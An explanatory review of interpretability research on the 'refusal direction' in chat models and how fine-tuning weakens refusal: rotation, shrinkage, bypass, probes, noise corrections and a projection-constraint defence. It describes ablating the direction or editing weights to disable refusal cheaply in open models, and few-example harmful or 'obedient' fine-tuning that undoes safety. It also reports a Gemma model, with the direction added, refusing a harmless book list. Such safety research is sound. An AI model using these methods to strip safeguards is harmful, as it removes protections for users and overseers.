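# How the refusal direction changes when fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

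## Refusal as a direction inside the model, and how fine-tuning weakens refusal

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama decline some requests. A user who asks how to make a bomb, for example, gets an apology and no instructions. Developers train this behaviour into a model after it has learned to predict text. An *aligned model* is a chat model with this training that refuses most harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in open chat models depends on one direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a request and writing an answer. Removing this *refusal direction* stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests.

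People customise an aligned model by training it further on their own data, which often weakens refusal. The resulting *fine-tuned model* may answer harmful requests that the aligned model refused, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Understanding what happens to the refusal direction requires a rough idea of how a model gets from a request to the first word of its answer.

### From a request to the first word of an answer

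A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (28 of them in Google's Gemma 7B). Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. As Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, write it, leaving out some details, the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

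$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ and $m$ are the outputs of attention and of the MLP. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Because layers only add to it, a signal from layer 12 is still there at layer 20 unless something in between has cancelled it. Whether layer 20 does anything with the signal is a separate matter, and it becomes important later.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. In an earlier forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues gave a rough picture in which early layers represent individual tokens, middle layers build more abstract features, and late layers translate those features into output words. They guessed that many different harmful requests produce one shared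 feature in the middle layers, something like "should refuse", which then leads the model to write a refusal.

Software wraps each request to a chat model in a *chat template*, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the answer should start. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the template tokens after the request can carry information about it. The *template's last token*, a line break in Llama-3.1, is also the last token of the input. It is a sensible place to look for the decision to refuse, because the model computes the first word of its answer there, and a refusal usually shows in its opening words ("Sorry", "I can't").

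Experiments support the emphasis on these tokens. Leong and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests of equal length in six chat models and found that, on harmful ones, attention at the final token shifts away from the request and towards the template. They then replaced activations on harmful requests with activations from harmless ones. Replacing them at the template tokens made the model more likely to begin complying than replacing them within the request did. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different method in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. In their forum post of the same title, they report that deleting the template tokens after the request makes a model refuse far fewer harmful instructions. They also found that activations at the template's last token cluster by whether the model is about to accept or refuse the request.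 Harmful requests that the model accepts sit among the other accepted requests, most of which are harmless.

### Computing the direction

The method of Arditi and colleagues is simple. They run the aligned model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, record the residual stream, average within each set and subtract. At layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ this gives

$$g_{\ell,t} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_{\ell,t}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_{\ell,t}(x),$$

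where $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ is the activation for request $x$. The vector $g$ is the *class gap*. Their harmful requests came from public test sets such as AdvBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. Averaging washes out what any single request is about. Whatever differs systematically between the sets remains, which could include style or topic as well as harm.

Scaling the gap $g$ to length 1 gives a direction, $\hat r = g / \lVert g \rVert$. The gap's direction and length can change independently. The *projection* of an activation $h$ is how far it extends along the direction, given by the dot product $\hat r^{\top} h$.

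Each combination of layer and template token has its own class gap, so there are many candidate directions. A large gap does not prove that the model uses that direction for anything. Arditi and colleagues therefore removed each candidate from the model, checked the model's answers to a separate set of harmful requests, and kept the direction whose removal reduced refusal the most. The chosen direction comes from the template's last token in most models and from a neighbouring template token in some.

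Removing a direction means subtracting each activation's projection on it:

$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} h).$$

They remove the refusal signal at every layer and every token, each time a part of the model writes to the residual stream, so that no later layer can write it back in. A permanent edit to the weights has the same effect, so refusal can be disabled with little compute in any model whose weights are public.

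Adding a direction, or *activation addition*, is

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \hat r,$$

at all tokens but only at the layer where $\hat r$ came from. The size of $\alpha$ needs some care. In the forum post, Arditi and colleagues chose it separately for each activation, so that the projection ended up equal to the average on harmful requests. With $\alpha = \lVert g \rVert$ instead, the addition is the class gap itself, and the average harmless activation at the chosen token lands exactly on the average harmful one. Removal shows whether refusal needs the direction, and addition whether the direction is enough to produce it.

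In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that affected refusal in both tests. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, with little effect on their other abilities, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning, saying this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues acknowledge a partial precedent from 2023, when Zou and colleagues raised Vicuna 13B's refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points by adding a harmfulness direction. But the idea of a refusal direction as a switch comes from Arditi and colleagues' 2024 result, which has carried over to newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports fewer refusals after removal and more after addition on Llama-3.1-8B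 and Qwen3-8B.

The name claims more than its inventors did. They called it a refusal direction for convenience and allowed that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing a person could put into words. They also left open how the model computes it from a harmful text and how it becomes a refusal. Zhao and colleagues have since narrowed this down with a neat test. They appended to each instruction a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, for the model to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions the answer is "No", and it generally stayed "No" when they added the refusal direction. It flipped to "Certainly" when they added a different direction, computed at the last token of the request. So the refusal direction seems to carry an inclination to decline more than a judgement about harm. (Whether one direction is the whole story is also in doubt, since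 later work finds several in the same model.)

### How fine-tuning weakens refusal

Two common forms of fine-tuning are full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) introduced the second method, which freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices whose product adds a low-rank correction to them. For GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

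*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a little training can undo refusal. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on several kinds of data, then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score before and after fine-tuning. The shares before fine-tuning differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

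| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples (10 epochs) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The top two rows are *harmful fine-tuning*, in which the examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers. Training on ten such examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and took five update steps in Llama-2. The "obedient agent" examples contain nothing toxic, but their purpose is still harmful, because they train the model to take on a persona that obeys without question. Training on ordinary instruction data, such as Alpaca and Dolly, is *benign fine-tuning*. It weakens refusals less, but the effect is harder to dismiss because it was unintended.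 The effect grew with higher learning rates and smaller batches, and refusals of requests about malware, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples. Its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose quickly.

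Fine-tuning on benign data can weaken refusal. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies 138 fine-tuned models, 84 of which complied with harmful requests more often by at least ten percentage points. One example compares the effects of two datasets, neither of which contains anything to suggest that robbing banks is acceptable. Asked for instructions on how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers, "I can't fulfill that request." After 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, the model opens its answer with "Plan the heist" and continues. After 200 LoRA steps on GSM8K instead, a collection of school maths word problems, it still refuses.

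So the Alpaca run changed the model in a way that the maths run did not, and the answers alone cannot show what changed. Qi and colleagues suggested that in the benign case the model forgets its earlier alignment, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but they did not test either explanation. A fine-tuned model may no longer separate harmful from harmless requests internally, or it may separate them as well as before and refuse less anyway. These two problems would need different repairs, but Cao and colleagues point out that they can produce the same refusal rate.

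In the aligned model, the bank request produces a large projection on the refusal direction at the template's last token, and later layers turn this projection into "I can't". Fine-tuning could have changed this process in three ways, and a single model may show a mixture of them.

The refusal direction may have turned (*rotation*). The fine-tuned model would still separate harmful requests from harmless ones and use that separation when it refuses, but along a different direction from the *original direction*, which is computed on the aligned model.

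Another possibility is *shrinkage*, where the direction stays the same but the class gap along it gets smaller. The bank request then lands closer to the harmless requests than it did before fine-tuning, and the push towards refusal is weaker.

In a *bypass*, the bank request still has a large projection onto the refusal direction, but the later layers no longer turn it into a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues for a similar account, in which benign fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that carries out refusal. If that is right, the model could still write the heist plan when the signal at the template's last token is at full strength.

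## How rotation, shrinkage and bypass are measured and told apart

Researchers run the same harmful and harmless requests through the fine-tuned model and the aligned model it came from, and read the residual stream at the same layer and token in both. This gives two class gaps, $g_A$ in the aligned model and $g_F$ in the fine-tuned one. Scaling these to length 1 gives the original direction $\hat r_A$ and the *re-estimated direction* $\hat r_F$. Rotation and shrinkage are changes in the gap itself. A bypass happens in later layers, so comparing the two gaps can't detect it.

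### Angle, length and projection

The usual measure of rotation is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, compute at every layer:

$$\cos\theta = \hat r_A^{\top}\hat r_F = \frac{g_A^{\top} g_F}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_F\rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the direction has not rotated, and 0 means the two directions are at right angles. The cosine does not depend on length, so the class gap could shrink to a tenth of its size while the cosine stayed at 1. This is one reason a high cosine is only weak reassurance that safety is intact. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which compares fine-tuned open models with the chat models they came from, reports that a cosine near 1 did not guarantee a small loss of safety.

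A low cosine is just as hard to interpret on its own. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B on a series of benign tasks, with and without safety examples mixed in. The refusal direction turned by about the same amount either way (cosines of 0.72 and 0.74), but the model refused 99% of harmful test requests with the safety examples and 15% without them.

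(Some papers report a different cosine, between a single activation and a direction. Asif and Amiri track one of this kind, between an activation and its projection on a set of refusal directions. It falls when the refusal signal makes up less of the activation, even if the directions themselves have stayed put, so they measure rotation separately.)

The ratio of gap lengths, $\lVert g_F\rVert / \lVert g_A\rVert$, measures shrinkage. Raw lengths can mislead because activations grow from layer to layer and differ in scale between models, so Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, divide the gap by the average length of the activations at its layer. This also makes sense because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so the gap's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the activation.

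The projection on the original direction, $\hat r_A^{\top}h$, comes closest to what the later layers of the aligned model responded to. In the fine-tuned model, the average harmful request projects further than the average harmless one by $\hat r_A^{\top} g_F$. In the aligned model the same difference is $\hat r_A^{\top} g_A = \lVert g_A\rVert$. Since $g_F = \lVert g_F\rVert\,\hat r_F$, the share of the gap kept along the original direction is

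$$s = \frac{\hat r_A^{\top} g_F}{\lVert g_A\rVert} = \frac{\lVert g_F\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert}\cos\theta .$$

The share of the projection kept after fine-tuning is the ratio of the gap's new length to its old length, times the cosine of the angle between the old and new gaps. If the projection has halved, the gap may have shrunk to half its length, turned by 60 degrees at full length, or done some of both, so shrinkage and rotation can't be told apart from the projection alone. For Mistral fine-tuned without safety examples, the gap's length fell from 2.89 to 2.08, a ratio of 0.72, and the cosine was 0.74, so shrinkage and rotation contributed about equally. The share kept was roughly 0.53, an approximation because the figures are averages over three runs.

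The identity also implies that a direction can turn without any loss of projection. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the gap's component along the original direction at 10 and adds a component of 10 at right angles to it. The gap turns by 45 degrees, but it also grows to 14.1, and $14.1 \times 0.707 = 10$. Later layers that respond only to the original direction would receive the same signal as before.

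### Spread, thresholds and probes

Average projections say nothing about how much individual requests scatter around them. A gap of 10 separates two classes well if the requests in each lie within 2 or 3 of their average, and badly if they lie within 20. The separation $d'$ takes this into account:

$$d' = \frac{m_H - m_B}{\sigma},$$

where $m_H$ and $m_B$ are the mean scores of harmful and harmless requests and $\sigma$ is their pooled standard deviation. The score can be a projection or the output of a probe. *Retention*, as Cao and colleagues define it, is $d'$ in the fine-tuned model divided by $d'$ in the aligned one. It can fall because the gap has shortened or because the spread has grown. In their models with weakened refusals both happened at the template's last token: the gap between mean scores fell to 0.53 of its aligned size while the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. So their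 median retention of 0.38 there does not mean that the gap itself shrank to 0.38.

Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt 2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Halving the separation from $d' = 8$ to $d' = 4$ therefore lowers AUROC only from practically 1 to 0.998.

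Neither measure changes if both classes shift by the same amount. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports such a shift during fine-tuning. A fixed probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers both fell until the harmful ones crossed its threshold, although the two classes remained separable. Later layers with a fixed threshold could stop triggering refusals for the same reason, without rotation or shrinkage. It is therefore worth checking whether the projections of harmless requests have also fallen before attributing a lower projection to a smaller gap between the classes.

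A *frozen probe* is a linear classifier, $w^{\top}h + b$, fitted on the aligned model's activations and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model's. A refitted probe has a new $w$ and $b$, fitted on the fine-tuned model's activations. If only the frozen probe gets worse, the information is still there but has moved to another direction. If the refitted probe gets worse too, a linear classifier can no longer recover all of the information. Cao and colleagues found some of both at the template's last token. In models with weakened refusals, frozen probes retained 0.38 of the separation and refitted probes retained 0.67. Refitted probes need testing on new requests, because a linear classifier with 4,096 coordinates can perfectly fit almost any labelling of a few hundred requests, including a random one.

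*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) calculates how much separation a frozen probe should lose when the gap between two class means rotates. The calculation assumes that the classes form two round clouds of equal spread and that the probe points along the original gap. If the gap turns by $\theta$, the distance between the means along the probe is multiplied by $\cos\theta$ and the spread stays the same, so the probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation, or 87% at 30 degrees. In four models fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% based on the angles, but they kept 88% to 98%. The likely explanation is that a probe's weights do not point exactly along the gap, and movement at right angles to the weights does not change its scores.

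For the same reason, the angle between two probes' weights is a poor measure of rotation. Tsatsos got cosines of 0.67 to 0.77 from the weights and 0.82 to 0.86 from the class gaps of the same models, and notes that two probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree. More fundamentally, a probe shows only that a model contains information, not that the model uses it.

### A worked example

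This example uses two coordinates of an activation. The first, $a$, is its projection on the original refusal direction, and the second, $b$, is its projection on a direction at right angles to that one. In the aligned model, harmless requests are centered at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. The later layers produce a refusal when $0.8a - 4$ is positive, or equivalently when $a$ is above 5. The average harmful request scores $+4$, so the model refuses it.

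Here are four ways in which fine-tuning could make the model comply. The harmless requests stay at (0, 0) throughout.

| Model | Harmful requests | Gap length | Cosine | Projection | $d'$, frozen | $d'$, refitted | Later layers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (10, 0) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 × 10 − 4 = +4 |
| Shrinkage | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 × 4 − 4 = −0.8 |
| Rotation | (4, 9.17) | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.8 × 4 − 4 = −0.8 |
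| Bypass, weaker response | (10, 0) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 |
| Bypass, higher threshold | (10, 0) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 × 10 − 9 = −1 |

Shrinkage and rotation produce the same projection, frozen $d'$ and score, so only the gap length, the cosine and the refitted probe distinguish them. The two bypassed models match the aligned one on every measure except the score, and nobody has a formula for the score in a real model.

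Rotation weakens refusal in this example because the later layers still respond to $a$. But fine-tuning changes those layers too, and they may come to respond to the new direction. Suppose they now respond to the projection on that direction, (0.4, 0.917). Harmful requests project 10 on it, so the score is $0.8 \times 10 - 4 = +4$. The model refuses exactly as it did before, even though the cosine is still 0.4 and the frozen probe still performs badly.

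Something like this could partly explain why the Mistral model trained with safety examples refused almost everything after its refusal direction rotated by a large angle. It can't fully explain it, because removing the re-estimated direction eliminated only about a fifth of that model's refusals.

### Restoring the projection to its aligned value

Activation addition can distinguish a bypass from rotation or shrinkage, but only if the amount added is chosen carefully. Adding an amount $t$ of the original direction raises $a$ by $t$. The shrunken and rotated models refuse harmful requests once $t$ exceeds 1. Of the two bypassed models, the one with a weaker response needs $t$ above 3.33, and the one with a higher threshold needs $t$ above 1.25. Adding the whole aligned class gap, $t = 10$, restores refusal in all four models. Increasing the strength until refusals return therefore shows that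 the later layers can still respond to the direction, but not why the model stopped refusing.

A better test restores the projection to its aligned value and goes no further. For each harmful request $x$, it compares the projections in the two models and adds the difference:

$$h'_F(x) = h_F(x) + \hat r_A\left(\hat r_A^{\top}h_A(x) - \hat r_A^{\top}h_F(x)\right).$$

In the shrunken and rotated models, the formula adds 6 on average, which brings $a$ from 4 back to 10. The score returns to $+4$, and the models refuse. In the bypassed models, the projection is already 10, so the formula adds nothing and the models still comply.

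If refusals return, the fall in projection was enough to suppress them, and the gap length and cosine show how much of the fall came from shrinkage and how much from rotation. If they don't return, bypass is the likely explanation, but the result could also mean that later layers now respond to a new direction. In the example above where the later layers changed with the signal, 10 units along the original direction have the effect of only 4. Adding each direction in turn to harmless requests shows which one the later layers respond to.

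Researchers can check this with the reverse experiment, lowering the projection in the aligned model to 4 and seeing whether the model starts to comply. If it keeps refusing, the fall in projection cannot by itself explain the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

The result also depends on where the experimenter intervenes, because the test covers every layer after that point. If the experimenter restores the signal at layer 12 and the fine-tuned layers 13 to 20 cancel it, refusals would not return, even though the last layers may still work as they did before fine-tuning. Repeating the test at each layer shows where the signal is lost.

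*Activation patching* is a broader version of the test. It copies the aligned model's entire activation into the fine-tuned model at one layer and token, which restores the signal regardless of which direction carries it. If the fine-tuned model still complies, the cause must lie in the later layers or in the information they receive from other tokens.

### How much of a cosine is noise

The class gap is estimated from a limited number of requests. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each kind, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 112. A different sample from the same sources would give a slightly different direction, so even two estimates from the same model have a cosine below 1.

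Write an estimate as $\hat g = g + e$, where $g$ is the true gap and $e$ is the error due to the choice of requests. Call the expected squared length of the error $\nu$. In thousands of dimensions, two independent errors are almost at right angles to each other and to $g$. The dot product of two estimates is then about $\lVert g\rVert^2$, while each has a squared length of about $\lVert g\rVert^2 + \nu$. Their expected cosine is therefore about

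$$\rho = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \nu}.$$

More requests reduce the error. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when one class is held fixed and the other is a random sample of $N$ examples, the variance of the difference in means is the sampled class's total variance over all coordinates, divided by $N$. If both classes are sampled, their two terms add. Suppose the gap has length 10 and each class has a total variance of 640. Even if the model has not changed, the expected cosine is 0.91 with 128 requests per class ($\nu = 10$) and 0.71 with 32 per class ($\nu = 40$).

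Noise can also disguise shrinkage as rotation. When two models have different true directions and different amounts of noise, the observed cosine is about

$$\cos\theta_{\text{obs}} \approx \cos\theta\,\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_F}.$$

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same formula for correlations between noisy measurements of different models. If the gap shrinks from 10 to 4 without turning, and $\nu = 10$ in both models, then $\rho_A = 0.91$ but $\rho_F = 16/26 = 0.62$. The observed cosine is 0.75, which looks like a turn of about 42 degrees. The error also inflates the estimated length of the shorter gap from 4 to about 5.1, so the shrinkage looks smaller than it is.

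Estimation error has less effect on the share kept along the original direction. If the researcher estimates $\hat r_A$ on one set of requests and measures the projections on another, the error in $\hat r_A$ lowers the projected gap by the same factor in both models, so it cancels out of the ratio.

A *split-half baseline* measures the noise by dividing the requests at random into two halves, computing a direction from each half in the same model, and averaging the cosine between the two directions over many splits. Doing this in each model gives $\rho_A$ and $\rho_F$ for half-sized samples. The cosine between the models should also compare the original direction from one half with the re-estimated direction from the other. Otherwise both directions come from the same requests, their errors partly coincide, and the cosine comes out too high. Dividing the cross-model cosine by $\sqrt{\rho_A\rho_F}$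 gives an estimate of the true cosine. The Spearman–Brown formula, $\rho = 2\rho_{1/2}/(1+\rho_{1/2})$, converts the half-sample reliability $\rho_{1/2}$ into the reliability $\rho$ of a full sample.

The correction is sometimes tiny, but it can change the conclusion. It changed Tsatsos's cosines by no more than 0.03. Nguyen and colleagues resampled their 256 pairs of prompts and mostly got cosines above 0.9, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of their fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. At those layers, a cosine of 0.8 between two models' refusal directions would not be evidence of rotation.

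Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, positive or negative. By that standard, a cosine of 0.4 is a close relationship. But random vectors are too lenient a baseline for the residual stream, where a few coordinates have enormous values and can dominate the cosine. In one of Tsatsos's model families, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used to compute it. After he divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the original model, the cosine stayed at about 0.82.

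He also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most of them turned about as much as the safety direction did. Cao and colleagues used a similar control, a frozen probe for the length of a request, which also lost separation at the template's last token in every fine-tuned model. Any fine-tuning seems to cause some change at that token, and only change beyond that amount could be specific to refusal.

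### Layer, token and the meaning of a re-estimated direction

Repeating Arditi and colleagues' search for the best layer and token on the fine-tuned model may select a different layer, and the cosine would then mix the effect of fine-tuning with ordinary differences between layers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado avoid this by fixing the layer in advance, at layer 16 for Mistral and layer 12 for Llama-3-8B. But at a fixed layer, a refusal signal that has moved elsewhere in the model will look as if it had weakened. It helps to measure at many layers, as Cao and colleagues do by taking the median over the layers between 50% and 95% of a model's depth.

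The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. In one set of models with weakened refusals, the frozen probes lost most of their separation at the template's last token but none at the request's last token. Researchers who measured only one of these tokens would reach different conclusions about what fine-tuning does, depending on which they chose.

The requests should come from the same sources for both models, since wording alone can change the measured direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed directions for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The directions differed noticeably but changed the model's behaviour about equally well.

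After fine-tuning has removed most refusals, the re-estimated direction (the class gap scaled to length 1) may no longer be a refusal direction, because even a model that never refuses can have a class gap.

The Mistral model trained without safety examples seems to be a case of this. It refused only 15% of harmful requests, and removing its re-estimated direction did not lower that figure. On average refusals even rose slightly, though the effect varied so much between repeated runs that it is best read as no effect. (In the aligned Mistral model, removing the original direction cut refusals by 42%, so the direction at that layer was only part of the mechanism to begin with.)

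Removing the estimated refusal direction is a convincing test when a model refuses often. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) shows how to run this test properly, with separate requests for estimation and evaluation and a random direction as a control. In its aligned models, removing the estimated direction cut the refusal rate from at least 92% to at most 6%, while removing a random direction had no effect. A model that hardly refuses has few refusals left to remove, so adding the re-estimated direction on harmless requests is more informative. If that does not produce refusals, a low cosine between the original and re-estimated directions shows only that harmful and harmless requests now differ along another direction, not that refusal has moved there.

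## Rotation: does the refusal direction point elsewhere after fine-tuning?

Du and colleagues make the most direct case that rotation weakens refusals. They observed the refusal direction rotating as three models lost their refusals, and a training method that reduced the rotation also preserved refusals. The observation is solid, but the training experiment is harder to interpret because the method limits something other than the angle.

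### How the direction turns during training

Du and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B with LoRA for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues from Alpaca. None of this data was meant to weaken safety. At checkpoints during training, they recomputed the class gap at the last input token in every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the original direction.

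The refusal direction rotated in all three models. Most of the rotation happened in the first epoch, and the last five epochs added little. In the two Llama models, the rotation increased with layer depth. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers but also large near the output. Du and colleagues suggest that the direction changes most in the first epoch because the model's errors are largest then, so training makes its biggest changes to the weights.

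The same training greatly weakened refusals. The average attack success rate rose from 6.1% to 61.2% in Llama-2, from 5.7% to 71.3% in Llama-3 and from 18.9% to 69.1% in Qwen2. Each average covers six tests, including four that use jailbreaks, which are harmful requests wrapped in wording meant to get round refusals. Much of the rise comes from the jailbreaks. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2's answers to plain AdvBench requests rose from 1.03 to 2.02, while its answers to one set of jailbreaks rose from 1.01 to 4.29.

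The two changes happened together, which is only weak evidence that one caused the other. If the early weight updates are the largest, almost everything inside the model will change most in the first epoch.

### The projection constraint

To test for a causal link, Du and colleagues added a term to the training loss. It penalises the model whenever an activation's projection on the original direction departs from its value before fine-tuning:

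$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\left|\,\hat r_{\ell}^{\top}h_{\ell,j} - \hat r_{\ell}^{\top}h^{0}_{\ell,j}\right|.$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $h_{\ell,j}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and answer token $j$ of a training example, $h^0_{\ell,j}$ is the same activation before fine-tuning, and $\hat r_\ell$ is the original direction at that layer. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

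They tried a mild constraint ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) throughout training, and a strong one ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) for a warm-up period followed by ordinary fine-tuning without the constraint. The warm-up took about four epochs for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2. The table gives average attack success rates and includes SWAT, an earlier method from the same group that doesn't use the refusal direction. SWAT shifts more of the early learning onto parts of the network that can change without much damage to safety.

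| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Mild constraint throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong early constraint | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| SWAT | 27.8% | 31.4% | 55.9% |
| Strong early constraint, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The constraint barely reduced reasoning accuracy at these settings, and it brought the cosine closer to 1, especially in the deeper layers. Constraining only the last layer helped less than constraining all of them (attack success was 48.3% against 28.8% in Llama-2). When Du and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into Llama-2's training data, the strong early constraint still lowered attack success from 67.1% to 39.8%.

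The constraint reduces both the rotation and the loss of refusals. Du and colleagues take this as strong support for their view that rotation is a key cause of the loss. But the penalty applies to projections onto the original direction. The class gap can turn by gaining a component at right angles to that direction, and the penalty ignores that component. The penalty does apply when the gap shrinks without turning, so if the constraint preserves refusals, it may do so by preventing shrinkage.

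The constraint covers activations from answers in the training data, nearly all of which is harmless. The penalty therefore most directly limits a general shift of harmless activations along the refusal direction, and it protects harmful requests only to the extent that their activations would have shifted too. Du and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that harmless data lie on one side of the direction, and they added the 1,000 safety examples to cover the other side. But safety examples also teach refusal directly. Adding them to ordinary fine-tuning, without the constraint, lowered Llama-2's attack success rate from 61.2% to 35.3%.

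A simpler explanation is that any penalty on activations in every layer keeps the model closer to its original state. Constraining the projection onto a random direction would show how much of the benefit comes from this effect alone, but Du and colleagues report no such run. A test for rotation would penalise only the part of the class gap perpendicular to the original direction and let the projection onto that direction fall.

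The results for Llama-3 are the least favourable to their account. The mild constraint lowered the model's attack success rate by only 8.6 points, which is not much more than chance might produce. Cao and colleagues found that repeating a fine-tuning run with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by 5 points at the median and by as much as 26. SWAT, which doesn't use the refusal direction, also did better on Llama-3 than the strong early constraint did. Rotation could still be a cause, because SWAT may happen to limit it too, but protecting refusals doesn't require deliberately holding the direction in place.

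### Movement along a fixed direction

The kind of general drift that the constraint would prevent does seem to happen. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after benign fine-tuning along two fixed directions. The first, a harmfulness direction, is the difference between average activations on harmless and harmful prompts at the prompt's last token. The second, a compliance direction, is the average activation over the tokens of compliant answers to harmful prompts, minus the average over the tokens of refusals to the same prompts. In the middle layers, the two directions are almost at right angles.

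They then projected the last input token's activation for a separate set of harmful prompts onto both directions, in the original and the fine-tuned model. After fine-tuning, the prompts moved a little towards the harmless side of the first direction and much further towards compliance on the second. The early layers hardly changed, and the shift began around the middle of the network. In a two-dimensional plot, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful prompts but has become more compliant in general.

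This can all happen without a direction rotating, because a shift shared by all requests can weaken refusals without changing the class gap. Evidence on which training data do the most damage is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues scored each training example by how far it would push the model along the compliance direction. Training on the high-scoring examples weakened safety considerably, while training on the low-scoring ones largely preserved it. Open-ended questions with long answers were the most likely to weaken safety.

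The comparison of the two shifts is uncertain, though, because activations may vary much more along one direction than along the other. The size of a shift means little until it is divided by the distance between the classes along that direction. Zhang and colleagues plotted projections only for harmful prompts, so their result does not show that harmless prompts moved by the same amount.

### Twenty public models

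If rotation were a main cause of weakened refusals, models whose refusal direction had rotated further should generally be less safe. *Safety Direction Adapter*, which is mainly about a repair for fine-tuned models, tests this on twenty models that other people had trained and published. It reports the cosine between each model's refusal direction and that of the official chat model, at a fixed layer near the middle of the network.

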